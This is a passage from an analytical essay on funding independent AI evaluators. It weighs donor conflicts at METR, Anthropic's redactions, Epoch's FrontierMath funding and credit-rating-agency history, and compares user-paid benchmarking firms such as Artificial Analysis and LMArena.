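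Other ties fit his description. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. In 2022 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

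Bak-Coleman judges the evaluators by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if every potential conflict were published in full. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money funded the evaluators. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that evaluators need the public's trust as well as actual independence.

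METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. It refuses money from AI companies and their employees, a stricter policy than many professional auditors follow. Transluce also has an independence policy, and will use the Forum's AEF-1 standard to describe its working conditions at OpenAI.

These policies address only part of the criticism. METR's stated ban on donations covers employees of frontier companies, but an early investor may own far more of a company than most of its employees do. The conflict test, in the passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, concerns staff working on a particular assessment, so it would apply more readily to an assessor who owns Anthropic shares than to a donor who does.

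Still, a donor has less control than a developer. None of the agreements described above lets a donor redact a report, approve staff or shut an evaluator out of a company. METR also has many donors, and losing any one of them might do little harm. That protection weakens if the donors share an interest. An evaluator with twenty equal donors would lose 5% of its income if one left, but 60% if twelve held shares in the same developer and left together.

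It is also hard to say which way donors would push. Donors who own shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring reports, while those who give because they fear AI might prefer alarming ones. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast could please both groups, since it warns of risk but is also good news for investors. METR's May criticism of Anthropic's evidence is a better test of donors' influence, because it is less obvious what a shareholder would gain from it.

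Bak-Coleman documents connections between people and organisations, but no case in which a donor changed a finding. His argument is strongest when it concerns trust, because even a completely honest evaluator can fail to convince people who know where its money came from, and findings are of little use to people who don't believe them.

### Documented influence: redactions and FrontierMath

METR's November assessment is a documented case of a developer controlling what the public could read. Anthropic's redactions left the main conclusions in place but removed most of the best evidence for them. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

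METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it described the remaining important redactions in the text. Some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. The absence of the hidden evidence is more serious because much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its reporting.

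Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, including the drop in estimated acceleration from about 1.9 to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration matters a great deal for forecasting, but readers are less able to assess it because, as Mowshowitz complained, Anthropic redacted material behind it.

But METR's access also exposed details of an estimate that Anthropic had left out of its public report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version, published in August, said that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, but by a factor of less than two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures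 that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but gave a misleading impression of how close that estimate was to the threshold. A captured evaluator would have had good reason to keep quiet about this, and Anthropic could have used its redaction rights to hide the private figures. The assessment therefore documents influence over the evidence, but also gives good reason to doubt that Anthropic controlled the verdict.

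In an earlier case, in November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced a benchmark without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. The benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding only after that announcement.

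OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, except a set that Epoch held back for checking. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's contract barred it from revealing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch's leaders later accepted that they should have pushed harder for the right to tell them.

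OpenAI's influence over disclosure is therefore on record. It could also have raised o3's score by training on the solutions, but there is no public evidence that it did. Readers could have allowed for that possibility if they had known about the funding and access in December. METR's readers could allow for Anthropic's influence in November 2026 because METR's agreement let it reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence, whereas Epoch's agreement had for a time kept it from revealing that OpenAI was involved at all.

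In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released o3 and reported a score of about 10%, so OpenAI's money had not stopped it from publishing a much less flattering number than OpenAI's own. The gap does not show that OpenAI's score was dishonest because, as Epoch pointed out, OpenAI might have used more computing power and had tested on a different set of problems.

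## What credit ratings show about who pays

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They grade bonds from AAA for the safest to D for those in default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are called "investment grade", and the rest are called "speculative" or "junk". Rating agencies offer the closest historical test of who should pay a monitor, because the same firms sold their ratings first to investors and later to the borrowers they rated.

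### From subscribers to borrowers

John Moody published the first securities ratings in April 1909, in a volume that he sold. No regulation required anyone to consult it. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) finds that the ratings still changed bond yields, the returns investors demand for holding bonds, so investors were paying for information that the market did not already have.

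This user-pays arrangement lasted about 60 years. In 1970, Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

The best-known explanation for the change is the spread of cheap photocopying. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite the economist Lawrence White, who pointed out that the two coincided. Once anyone could copy a rating manual for a few cents a page, it was much harder to keep people who hadn't paid from using the ratings.

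Other explanations concern the issuers. The railway company Penn Central collapsed in 1970, which alarmed investors and gave sound borrowers a reason to pay for proof that they were sound. American bank regulators had restricted banks' holdings of speculative bonds since the 1930s, which also made high ratings valuable. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of officially recognised agencies. Moody's and S&P had already started charging issuers by then, so the category can't have caused the change, though it gave issuers another reason to keep paying.

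These explanations are compatible. Photocopying made income from selling rating manuals less secure, and issuers' need for ratings meant that agencies could charge them instead. AI evaluators face both pressures, because a published report is even easier to copy than a manual and developers have good reasons to want a favourable one.

Economic models also suggest that free-riding is the main weakness of user-pays ratings. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, found that user-pays ratings are efficient if they can overcome free-riding but otherwise produce too little information. In Bongaerts's *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (2019), agencies paid by investors produce more accurate ratings than those paid by issuers, but free-riding helps keep them from taking over the market. In 2008, three issuer-paid agencies, Moody's, S&P and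 Fitch, had more than 90% of the market.

### What happened to S&P's ratings

For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this period to test whether charging issuers made S&P more generous once it also made the switch. The paper compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A change in the economy or in a bond's risk should affect both ratings, so a change in the difference between them points to a change in one agency's standards.

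Before July 1974, Moody's rated the bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The higher rating reduced an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved it $51,000 a year, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or that had lower credit quality. These are the cases in which the agency has most to gain from pleasing the issuer, or the issuer has most to gain from a better rating.

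Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, since S&P could have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies predicted defaults more accurately and sooner after they began charging issuers, relative to agencies that investors still paid, and therefore interpreted the more optimistic ratings as better informed.

Access to private information is a plausible reason. According to Becker and Milbourn, agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them. An issuer's payment may therefore give an agency both better evidence and a reason to be lenient, much as a developer's cooperation does for an embedded evaluator. Private information probably matters most for weaker borrowers, which would explain part of the pattern in S&P's ratings. It is harder to see why private information would favour the bonds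 whose issuers paid the largest fees.

### Fitch and Egan-Jones

Many policymakers expected more competition to improve ratings. Evidence on this later came from two smaller agencies: Fitch, which charged issuers as its larger rivals did, and Egan-Jones, which charged investors.

Fitch was founded in 1913 but became a serious competitor only after a merger in 1997. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings that year and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used this uneven growth to study how S&P and Moody's responded between 1995 and 2006, controlling for permanent differences between industries and for trends common to all of them.

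Moody's and S&P gave more generous ratings where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the two agencies' ratings were higher by the equivalent of raising between one firm in nine and one in five by one step (such as from A− to A), depending on the statistical controls. Their ratings also became less closely related to bond yields.

The ratings also became worse at predicting default. The most important dividing line on the scale is between investment grade and speculative grade. In one version of the analysis, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large.

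Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch expanded, which is evidence against the possibility that Fitch had expanded where default was already hard to predict. They also found that Fitch's growth was not related to growth in borrowing. Their evidence comes from comparing industries, not from an experiment, and it covers only corporate ratings.

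Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, had the opposite effect. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings before and after Egan-Jones began covering the same firms. The data covered 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the study (2014). S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in the risk of default, which Xia estimated separately with a standard financial model. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades.

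S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones gave a lower rating than its own. If S&P had been copying a well-informed rival, it should have responded to higher ratings too. Xia argues instead that S&P had become more worried about its reputation, since investors could now see when it was slow to report bad news. But Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover and when, so whatever drew its attention to a firm may also have drawn S&P's.

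Evidence from China supports the same conclusion. *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements from issuer- versus investor-paid rating agencies* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes research on China Bond Rating, an agency founded in 2010 that combines investor payment with a public-utility model. After it entered the market, nine traditional agencies inflated their ratings less and their announcements became more informative.

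A monitor paid by users can also affect the companies it judges. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began covering their firms. The effect was larger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings.

### Why the chooser matters

Competition makes a monitor try harder to please whoever chooses it. In Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, clients use a monitor's reports to decide whom to help, so under a suitable assessment rule they leave a monitor that watches too little. But a debt issuer wants to borrow cheaply, so it has a reason to leave a rating agency that grades it too low.

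Becker and Milbourn give a related explanation based on reputation. An agency that turns down easy money now does so to protect its future profits. If a rival is going to take some of those profits anyway, the agency has less reason to turn the money down. This would apply even if no issuer threatened to leave.

They contrast rating agencies with the analysts who recommend shares. Other researchers have found that competition has good effects among these analysts, whom investors pay indirectly for the recommendations they use. But the analysts also make short-term predictions, whereas an agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it is due. The analysts' better results could therefore come from faster feedback as well as from the source of their pay.

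Competition can improve ratings even when the rated company pays. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that insurers' ratings became more informative when S&P challenged the only established agency. A second rating can add a lot of information when there was previously only one.

Xia's results are encouraging for AI evaluation because Egan-Jones improved the quality of S&P's ratings without replacing S&P. A small evaluator accountable to users might make larger, developer-paid evaluators more careful. It would need enough access to reach its own conclusions, which is harder to get for an unreleased AI model than for a public company that has to publish its accounts.

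### Shopping for a good rating

An issuer that can choose between agencies may get a misleading rating even if every agency is honest. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model an issuer that sees an agency's proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. If it dislikes the rating, it can try another agency. Some investors understand this, but "trusting" investors take any published rating at face value and do not consider that others may have gone unpublished.

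Suppose an investment is bad and each agency independently has an 80% chance of recognising this. The table shows how likely the issuer is to find at least one agency that mistakenly calls the investment good.

| Number of agencies the issuer can try | Chance of at least one good rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |

Each agency reports what it believes, but the issuer publishes only the ratings that err in its favor. Meta could similarly choose which results to publish when it privately tested model variants on Chatbot Arena.

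In the model, agencies can also lie. An agency that thinks an investment is bad will earn nothing by saying so, because the issuer won't buy the rating. If it calls the investment good, it collects its fee but loses its future profits if the investment defaults and investors discover the lie. Inflating the rating therefore pays when:

fee > e × p × ρ

Here e is the chance that the agency's bad opinion is correct, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the value of the agency's future profits. This is the capture inequality again, with default as the event that exposes the monitor. If e is 0.8, p is 0.1 and ρ is ten times the fee, the expected loss from lying is 0.8 times the fee, so the agency lies. If p rises to 0.2, the expected loss rises to 1.6 times the fee, so the agency tells the truth.

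Agencies are therefore more tempted to inflate ratings in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors trust ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* also links the value of an agency's reputation to economic conditions, including its fee income and the likelihood of default.

A second rating agency can give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating. In a model by Bolton and colleagues, one agency often produces a better outcome than two, and in a two-period version it always does. This is partly because trusting investors buy too much when they see one good rating and don't know about a bad one.

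A single agency is not necessarily the best choice everywhere. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so a company can't hide a low rating by declining to buy it. Becker and Milbourn concluded that ratings shopping did not explain their results for Fitch.

Issuers can shop for ratings more easily with structured products, which are securities backed by pools of mortgages or other loans. An agency needs the issuer's private data to rate these securities, so the issuer can avoid a rating by withholding the data. A developer can likewise avoid an evaluation of an unreleased AI model by withholding access to it.

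In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, that issuers would pay them upfront, whatever rating the agencies proposed. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for the best one unless they must also disclose every rating they request. An agency that has already been paid may also put less effort into getting the rating right. OpenAI has said that its payments to consultants never depended on their findings, which addresses inflation in the same way but does not settle which results become public.

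### Do agencies gain from being lenient?

Some evidence suggests that the market rewards leniency. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* found that Moody's and Fitch earned larger fees and gained market share after they recalibrated some of their ratings in a way that gave their clients better grades and lower borrowing costs.

S&P's experience with securities backed by commercial mortgages is more troubling. After S&P made a procedural mistake, issuers stopped hiring it for a large part of that market. Baghai and Becker found in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* that S&P then eased its standards relative to other agencies and won back some of the lost business.

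A rating agency that depends on issuers can win back business by becoming more attractive to them, whatever investors think of it. Baghai and Becker's evidence suggests that issuers cared about more than accuracy. Many arguments for trusting a paid monitor, however, assume that losing its reputation will make it stricter.

Income from other services can have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Baghai and Becker, which found that agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that also bought non-rating services from them. Accenture's consulting work on Claude could create the same pressure.

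### When reputation is enough

The agencies' usual defence is that no single fee is worth their reputation. Some evidence from ordinary corporate bonds supports this. Becker and Milbourn cite research which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, before Fitch had gained much of its market share.

Qin and Zhou (2025) also found little support for the idea that investor payment guarantees better ratings. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, they compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with each of the three large issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. The issuer-paid agencies differed so much from one another that neither payment model produced better ratings overall.

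Structured products were a harder test, and the agencies failed it. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that reputation can keep an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. According to Bolton and colleagues, the model in *Rating the raters* can also produce cycles in which an agency builds a reputation for accuracy and then exploits it by selling inflated ratings.

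Suppose issuers of complex products would all leave a strict agency, and an agency caught inflating their ratings would lose all its business. Under the capture inequality, an agency with a 20% chance of being caught is better off being honest only while complex products bring in less than 20% of its income.

By the mid-2000s, rating structured products had become a large and very profitable business. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. The business also depended on a few customers. In a sample the SEC examined, 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals for securities backed by subprime mortgages, and 11 firms arranged 92% of the deals for a more complex product built from such securities. Losing one of these customers would have hurt an agency much more than losing an ordinary bond issuer.

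Investors also had trouble telling good ratings of these products from bad ones. *Believe Only What You See* explains the contrast with ordinary bonds by arguing that investors can verify bond ratings but effectively cannot verify ratings of structured products. Evaluations of frontier AI resemble ratings of structured products in both respects. There are few developers, and if an evaluator says that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, years without a catastrophe reveal little about whether the evaluator was right.

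### Leniency in an ordinary market

The failure of structured ratings could have been an exception, caused by unusual products and a housing boom. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) tested this in an older and simpler market, the roughly $900 billion of corporate loans whose interest rates depend on the borrower's credit rating.

A 2005 loan to the Walt Disney Company shows why these contracts are useful for detecting leniency. Disney could borrow up to $2.25 billion. Its interest rate would not change if its rating fell from A+ to A, but a further downgrade to A− would raise the rate by 0.01 percentage points, costing Disney up to $225,000 a year. This difference should not matter to an agency that cared only about credit risk, but one that wanted to please Disney would be more reluctant to make the second downgrade.

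Herpfer and Maturana found that credit rating agencies were reluctant to make downgrades that were expensive for the borrower. When a downgrade was more expensive by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between cases), it was 0.67 percentage points less likely in a given quarter, a 26% reduction, from about 2.6% to 1.9%. The agencies were also slower to make expensive downgrades. The effect was stronger when a particular agency's rating determined the interest rate, especially for potentially more profitable clients.

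The pattern holds up well against two other explanations. It remains when the comparison uses only changes over time within the same loan, so it does not depend on better borrowers choosing different contracts. It also appeared after a collapse in commodity prices, when everyone could see that the affected companies were in trouble, which makes it less likely that borrowers facing an expensive downgrade caused it by hiding bad news from the agencies.

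Punishment did not seem to make the rating agencies stricter. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over their ratings before the financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to quality. But Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became less lenient in this market afterwards, and the agencies' behaviour was largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

Banks that made the loans seem to have understood the risk of inflated ratings. They charged higher interest where downgrades would be more expensive, and they were more likely to sell those loans to other investors. The buyers, such as mutual funds, demanded much less compensation for that risk, so the least informed users bore more of the cost.

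Large investors do not dismiss issuer-paid ratings altogether. Nguyen and colleagues examined large investors' trades in company shares between 1999 and 2017. Investors sold around downgrades by Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, but not around those by the three issuer-paid agencies, perhaps because the issuer-paid downgrades came too late to be news. But they bought around the issuer-paid agencies' upgrades and not around Egan-Jones's, the opposite of what we would expect if they thought issuer-paid upgrades were worthless.

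### Investors who want high grades

Having users pay for evaluations protects accuracy only if users want accurate findings. Investors often do, but many also have to satisfy rules based on ratings. Some pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers must keep more capital in reserve against lower-rated bonds.

Suppose two bonds are both rated A, but one pays 6% a year and the other 5% because the market considers the second safer. An insurer that buys the 6% bond earns more without having to hold more capital. If that bond were rated BBB instead, the insurer would welcome an upgrade to A even if it knew the bond was no safer. The rating would be useful as permission to buy the bond, whether or not it told the insurer anything about the risk.

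Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found signs of such a conflict at Egan-Jones, whose customers were investors. The agency tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields, which Fazeli interprets as a service to investors who want those yields without the additional capital requirements. Issuer fees cannot explain this pattern, though the evidence covers only one agency.

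Investors who already own a bond have reason to dislike a downgrade, since it can lower the bond's price or force them to sell. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a comment that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

An investor who has bet against a bond would prefer a downgrade. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones in January 2013 for misstatements in its application for official recognition. Egan-Jones had said it did not know whether its subscribers were betting on or against particular securities, but its staff knew some clients' positions. The case does not show that Egan-Jones changed a rating to suit a client, but it had the knowledge needed to do so.

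Cole and Cooley argue that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than the choice of who pays. The buyers of Moody's first volume had no rules to satisfy, so an inflated rating could only mislead them. Users of AI evaluations may want accurate evaluations or lenient ones. A hospital choosing a model to advise patients would want to know its faults, but if a law required the hospital to use only models that had passed an audit, it could also benefit from an auditor that passed nearly everything.

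## Charging the buyers, insurers and governments that rely on AI evaluations

Like the buyers of Moody's first volume, who wanted accurate ratings, many people who rely on AI models want accurate evaluations and could pay for them without involving the developer. Whether they would pay enough depends on what they would get and whether others could get it without paying.

### What each payer would buy

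A business choosing an AI model mostly wants to know how well the model will do the work that business needs. A law firm might pay to learn how often a model invents citations, and a bank might pay to learn whether customers can trick it into revealing account details. Either could keep the results private, and would usually want to, since competitors could use them too.

However, business buyers can pay only for tests that an evaluator has enough access to run. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies adopting AI rarely have the information from the developer that they would need to test it properly in their own setting. Even if many customers paid for tests of the finished product, the evaluator could still lack access to the developer's training records.

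An insurer needs data to set its prices, and it also has an unusual interest in faults that affect many customers at once. If 1,000 policyholders rely on the same model and each is covered for up to $5 million, a single fault could in principle cost the insurer $5 billion. That could make an insurer willing to pay far more for evaluations than any one of its customers would.

An insurer can keep an evaluator's report confidential, but others can infer some of what it learned from its premiums. If it doubles the premium for companies that use a particular model, rival insurers can do the same without buying the report. This hurts the insurer but gives everyone else a warning about the model for free.

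Insurers can also make an audit a condition of cover. The AI Underwriting Company, where two of Brundage's co-authors work, combines audits with insurance. If the company seeking cover has to pay for the audit, the evaluated party is still funding its own evaluation. But the insurer loses money if a lenient auditor misses something, whereas a rating agency doesn't have to repay investors when a bond it called safe defaults. An insurer that excludes AI-related harm from its policies, however, has no reason to care how likely that harm is. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' outstanding requests for such exclusions quickly.

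Investors would pay for a check on a developer's claims about its models, its security or its likely liabilities. The findings are worth most to an investor while other investors don't have them. Short sellers may be glad to see bad news come out once they have placed their bets, but existing shareholders would prefer that it never did. Investors have one advantage over most other payers because a developer that needs their money has a reason to give them access. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with potential acquirers under tightly controlled terms, but such terms would probably also stop an investor from publishing what it found.

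Governments also buy AI, and they can make evaluator access a condition of large contracts. They lose less than businesses do when others read the report. A health ministry, for example, doesn't compete with the private hospitals that would benefit. Outside defence, governments therefore have little commercial reason for secrecy. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with stricter ones for high-stakes areas such as health and defence. An agency that has already chosen its supplier may be less enthusiastic about an evaluation, because a bad report would expose its mistake.

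### A $10 million evaluation with 1,000 buyers

Suppose an evaluation costs $10 million and each of 1,000 businesses would gain $50,000 from reading the evaluator's report. Together they would gain $50 million, five times the cost. The table shows what the evaluator earns if it charges $20,000 a copy.

| What happens to the report | Buyers who pay | Income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays private | 1,000 | $20 million | $10 million profit |
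| It leaks to half of the buyers | 500 | $10 million | Breaks even |
| It leaks to 80% of the buyers | 200 | $4 million | $6 million loss |
| The evaluator publishes it at once | 0 | Nothing | $10 million loss |

If the report stays private, everyone involved gains, and each buyer ends up $30,000 better off. If it leaks to 80% of the buyers, the evaluator can break even only by charging the other 200 the full $50,000, so they would gain nothing by buying. Buyers who expect a leak may also delay paying, even before they have a copy. Cheap photocopying probably reduced sales of the rating agencies' manuals in a similar way.

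The evaluator could instead promise to publish the report and ask for pledges, going ahead only if they reached $10 million. That protects buyers from paying for an evaluation that never happens. But if it takes 500 pledges of $20,000 and 600 businesses look likely to sign, any one of them can drop out, save $20,000 and still read the report. If more than 100 drop out, the pledges fall short and the evaluation doesn't go ahead.

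### When one buyer pays for everything

Free-riding would matter less if a single buyer valued the evaluation at more than $10 million, since that buyer would pay for it even if no one else did. Few ordinary customers have that much at stake in one model, but a company that resells the model or owns part of its developer might. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell Anthropic's models through their own cloud services.

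Suppose a cloud company would gain $15 million from learning about a model's faults before its customers did, and an evaluation costs $10 million. A private evaluation would leave the company $5 million better off. But if the evaluator insists on publishing, there is also a one-in-five chance that a bad report will cost the company $100 million in sales and share value. That is an expected loss of $20 million, so the company won't commission the evaluation.

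This payer has much the same reason as the developer to keep bad findings quiet, and it would supply the evaluator's entire income for the project. Charging users protects an evaluator's independence only if the users' interests differ from the developer's, and the users most able to pay alone are often those whose interests are closest to the developer's.

### Selling a finding and publishing it too

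An evaluator that depends on selling its findings has to withhold them from most people, but the findings that matter most for public safety are the most widely needed. There are several ways to reduce this conflict.

One is to sell early access and publish later. Suppose each buyer in the example loses a tenth of the report's value for every month it waits. If the evaluator publishes after one month, nobody will pay more than $5,000 to see the report early, and the evaluator can raise at most $5 million. To cover its costs, it would need to delay publication by two months, and every buyer would have to pay the maximum.

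That is a long time to leave the public unaware of a dangerous fault, and a long time in the life of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Early access is therefore easier to sell for AI than for most things, but the findings may be out of date by the time everyone else gets them.

Another approach is to publish the main result and charge for the detail. AIMultiple, which benchmarks business software and AI, publishes its results, methods and rankings for free and sells the run logs, prompts and scores on individual tasks. Engineers may well pay for those. But the evaluator's income then depends on leaving something valuable out of the free version, which is harmless if it leaves out run logs but could do harm if it leaves out a serious warning.

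Evaluators of frontier models may have little detail left to sell. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. Insurers and business buyers would be among the outsiders. Evaluators also shouldn't sell some evidence, such as a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, to just anyone.

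Tailored testing fits better with publication because each result is of little use to anyone but the buyer. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, users and setting that the evaluator examined, so a hospital couldn't simply rely on a bank's. An evaluator could publish its general tests and sell tailored ones. If each tailored job brought in $20,000 more than it cost, 500 jobs would pay for the $10 million general evaluation. The published work would help attract customers, but the evaluator would have no obligation to keep publishing. A rival that published nothing could also charge less for tailored tests.

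An insurer or a procurement rule could deal with free-riding more directly by requiring each buyer to hold its own evaluation, so that reading somebody else's report wouldn't be enough. Without a requirement, officially approving evaluators does not create demand for them. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn a state designation as independent verifiers, but it doesn't require anyone who develops or uses AI to hire one, as Kalkar and colleagues note.

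Evaluation requirements can also lead buyers to prefer evaluations that are easy to pass, much as rules based on credit ratings made some investors want high ratings. An insurer has a financial reason to reject worthless passes, at least if it expects claims soon enough to notice, but a procurement officer who only has to check that a certificate exists has no such reason.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

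Buyers would underpay for some findings even if nobody could get them for free. A business will pay to avoid its own losses, but it has much less reason to pay for findings about harm to strangers unless a court or its customers would hold it responsible.

Buyers and insurers undervalue tests most when the risk is catastrophic, because they would bear only part of the loss. Suppose a test would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000, which makes it worth $100 million to the world. A company with $200 million of assets can't lose more than that, so on financial grounds it would value the test at no more than $20,000. Even 1,000 such companies would together value it at no more than $20 million, a fifth of its worth to the world. An insurer's losses are also limited, either by its policy limits or by bankruptcy.

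The companies would probably pay even less than this. A buyer can avoid an ordinary fault by choosing another model, but a large enough catastrophe would harm the buyer whichever model it had chosen. A finding about that risk is most useful to those who can fix the model or stop its release, usually the developer or a government.

Kalkar and colleagues conclude that developers rather than end users should pay for verification, because developers introduce the risks and profit from the products. They cite the economist Steven Shavell's argument that people engaged in a risky activity tend to know more about the risk than others do, but may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. Developers might recover some of the cost by charging customers more, which weakens the fairness argument. The stronger reason to charge developers is that their money could pay for tests that no customer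 would order.

Kalkar and colleagues also complain that current American laws and proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect the everyday use of AI by schools, employers and other organisations. User fees favour the evaluation of everyday uses. They are a plausible way to pay for testing whether a hiring tool works, but a poor way to pay for research into loss of control.

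### What commercial benchmarking firms sell

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models on ability, speed and price, is one of the better examples of users paying for evaluation. It had just over 20 staff at the start of 2026, when its founders described the business in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Its main website is free, but large companies pay for reports and advice on choosing and running models, and for private tests built to their specifications.

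According to Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, a Pro subscription for one person costs $417 a month, or about $5,000 a year, and larger organisations negotiate their own price. About 2,000 Pro subscriptions would pay for a single $10 million evaluation, with nothing left for the company's other work.

Artificial Analysis covers topics that reflect its customers' needs. In September 2026 it launched an index of how well AI agents find and fix security vulnerabilities, a skill that almost any large business could use (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index combined open tests with tests from industry partners, including IBM and NVIDIA. Both develop AI models, so even a benchmark designed around buyers' needs can depend on help from sellers.

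Artificial Analysis also sells private benchmarking to companies that build AI and invites model labs to ask about support for their launches, so it is only partly user-funded. Its rules bar AI providers from paying for results, changes to its methods or a place on the website. AIMultiple, by contrast, tells vendors that want to be benchmarked to subscribe to its benchmarking services.

A rule against buying results is more convincing when the evaluator can check that the model it tests is the one customers get. A developer could supply a special version for testing and sell a worse one to the public. The founders of Artificial Analysis told Latent Space that they open accounts under other names and repeat their tests as ordinary customers. They said no lab had objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't manipulate the results either. Rivalry between developers can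 thus protect an evaluator that takes some of their money. But embedded evaluators can't use this check on the models they examine, because those models aren't on sale.

Other firms get more of their revenue from developers. Design Arena, which ranks AI-generated designs, had about 5.3 million users in August 2026 and charged them nothing, according to Sacra's *Design Arena*. Most of its revenue comes from a few business customers, and frontier labs pay it for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and launch-day benchmarking. Developers are easier to charge than readers because they want something the public ranking doesn't provide.

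### LMArena's free rankings

The company behind Chatbot Arena has taken this approach furthest. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, later operated as LMArena, and is now called Arena. Its users ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that anyone can read for free.

In September 2025 LMArena started selling AI Evaluations, a detailed analysis of how models perform with its users, to developers and other businesses. A press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. Annualised revenue was $30 million in December and reached $100 million by June, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Artificial Analysis would need about 20,000 Pro subscribers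 to take in as much. LMArena's customers pay for what they use, so it can't count on the same income every year.

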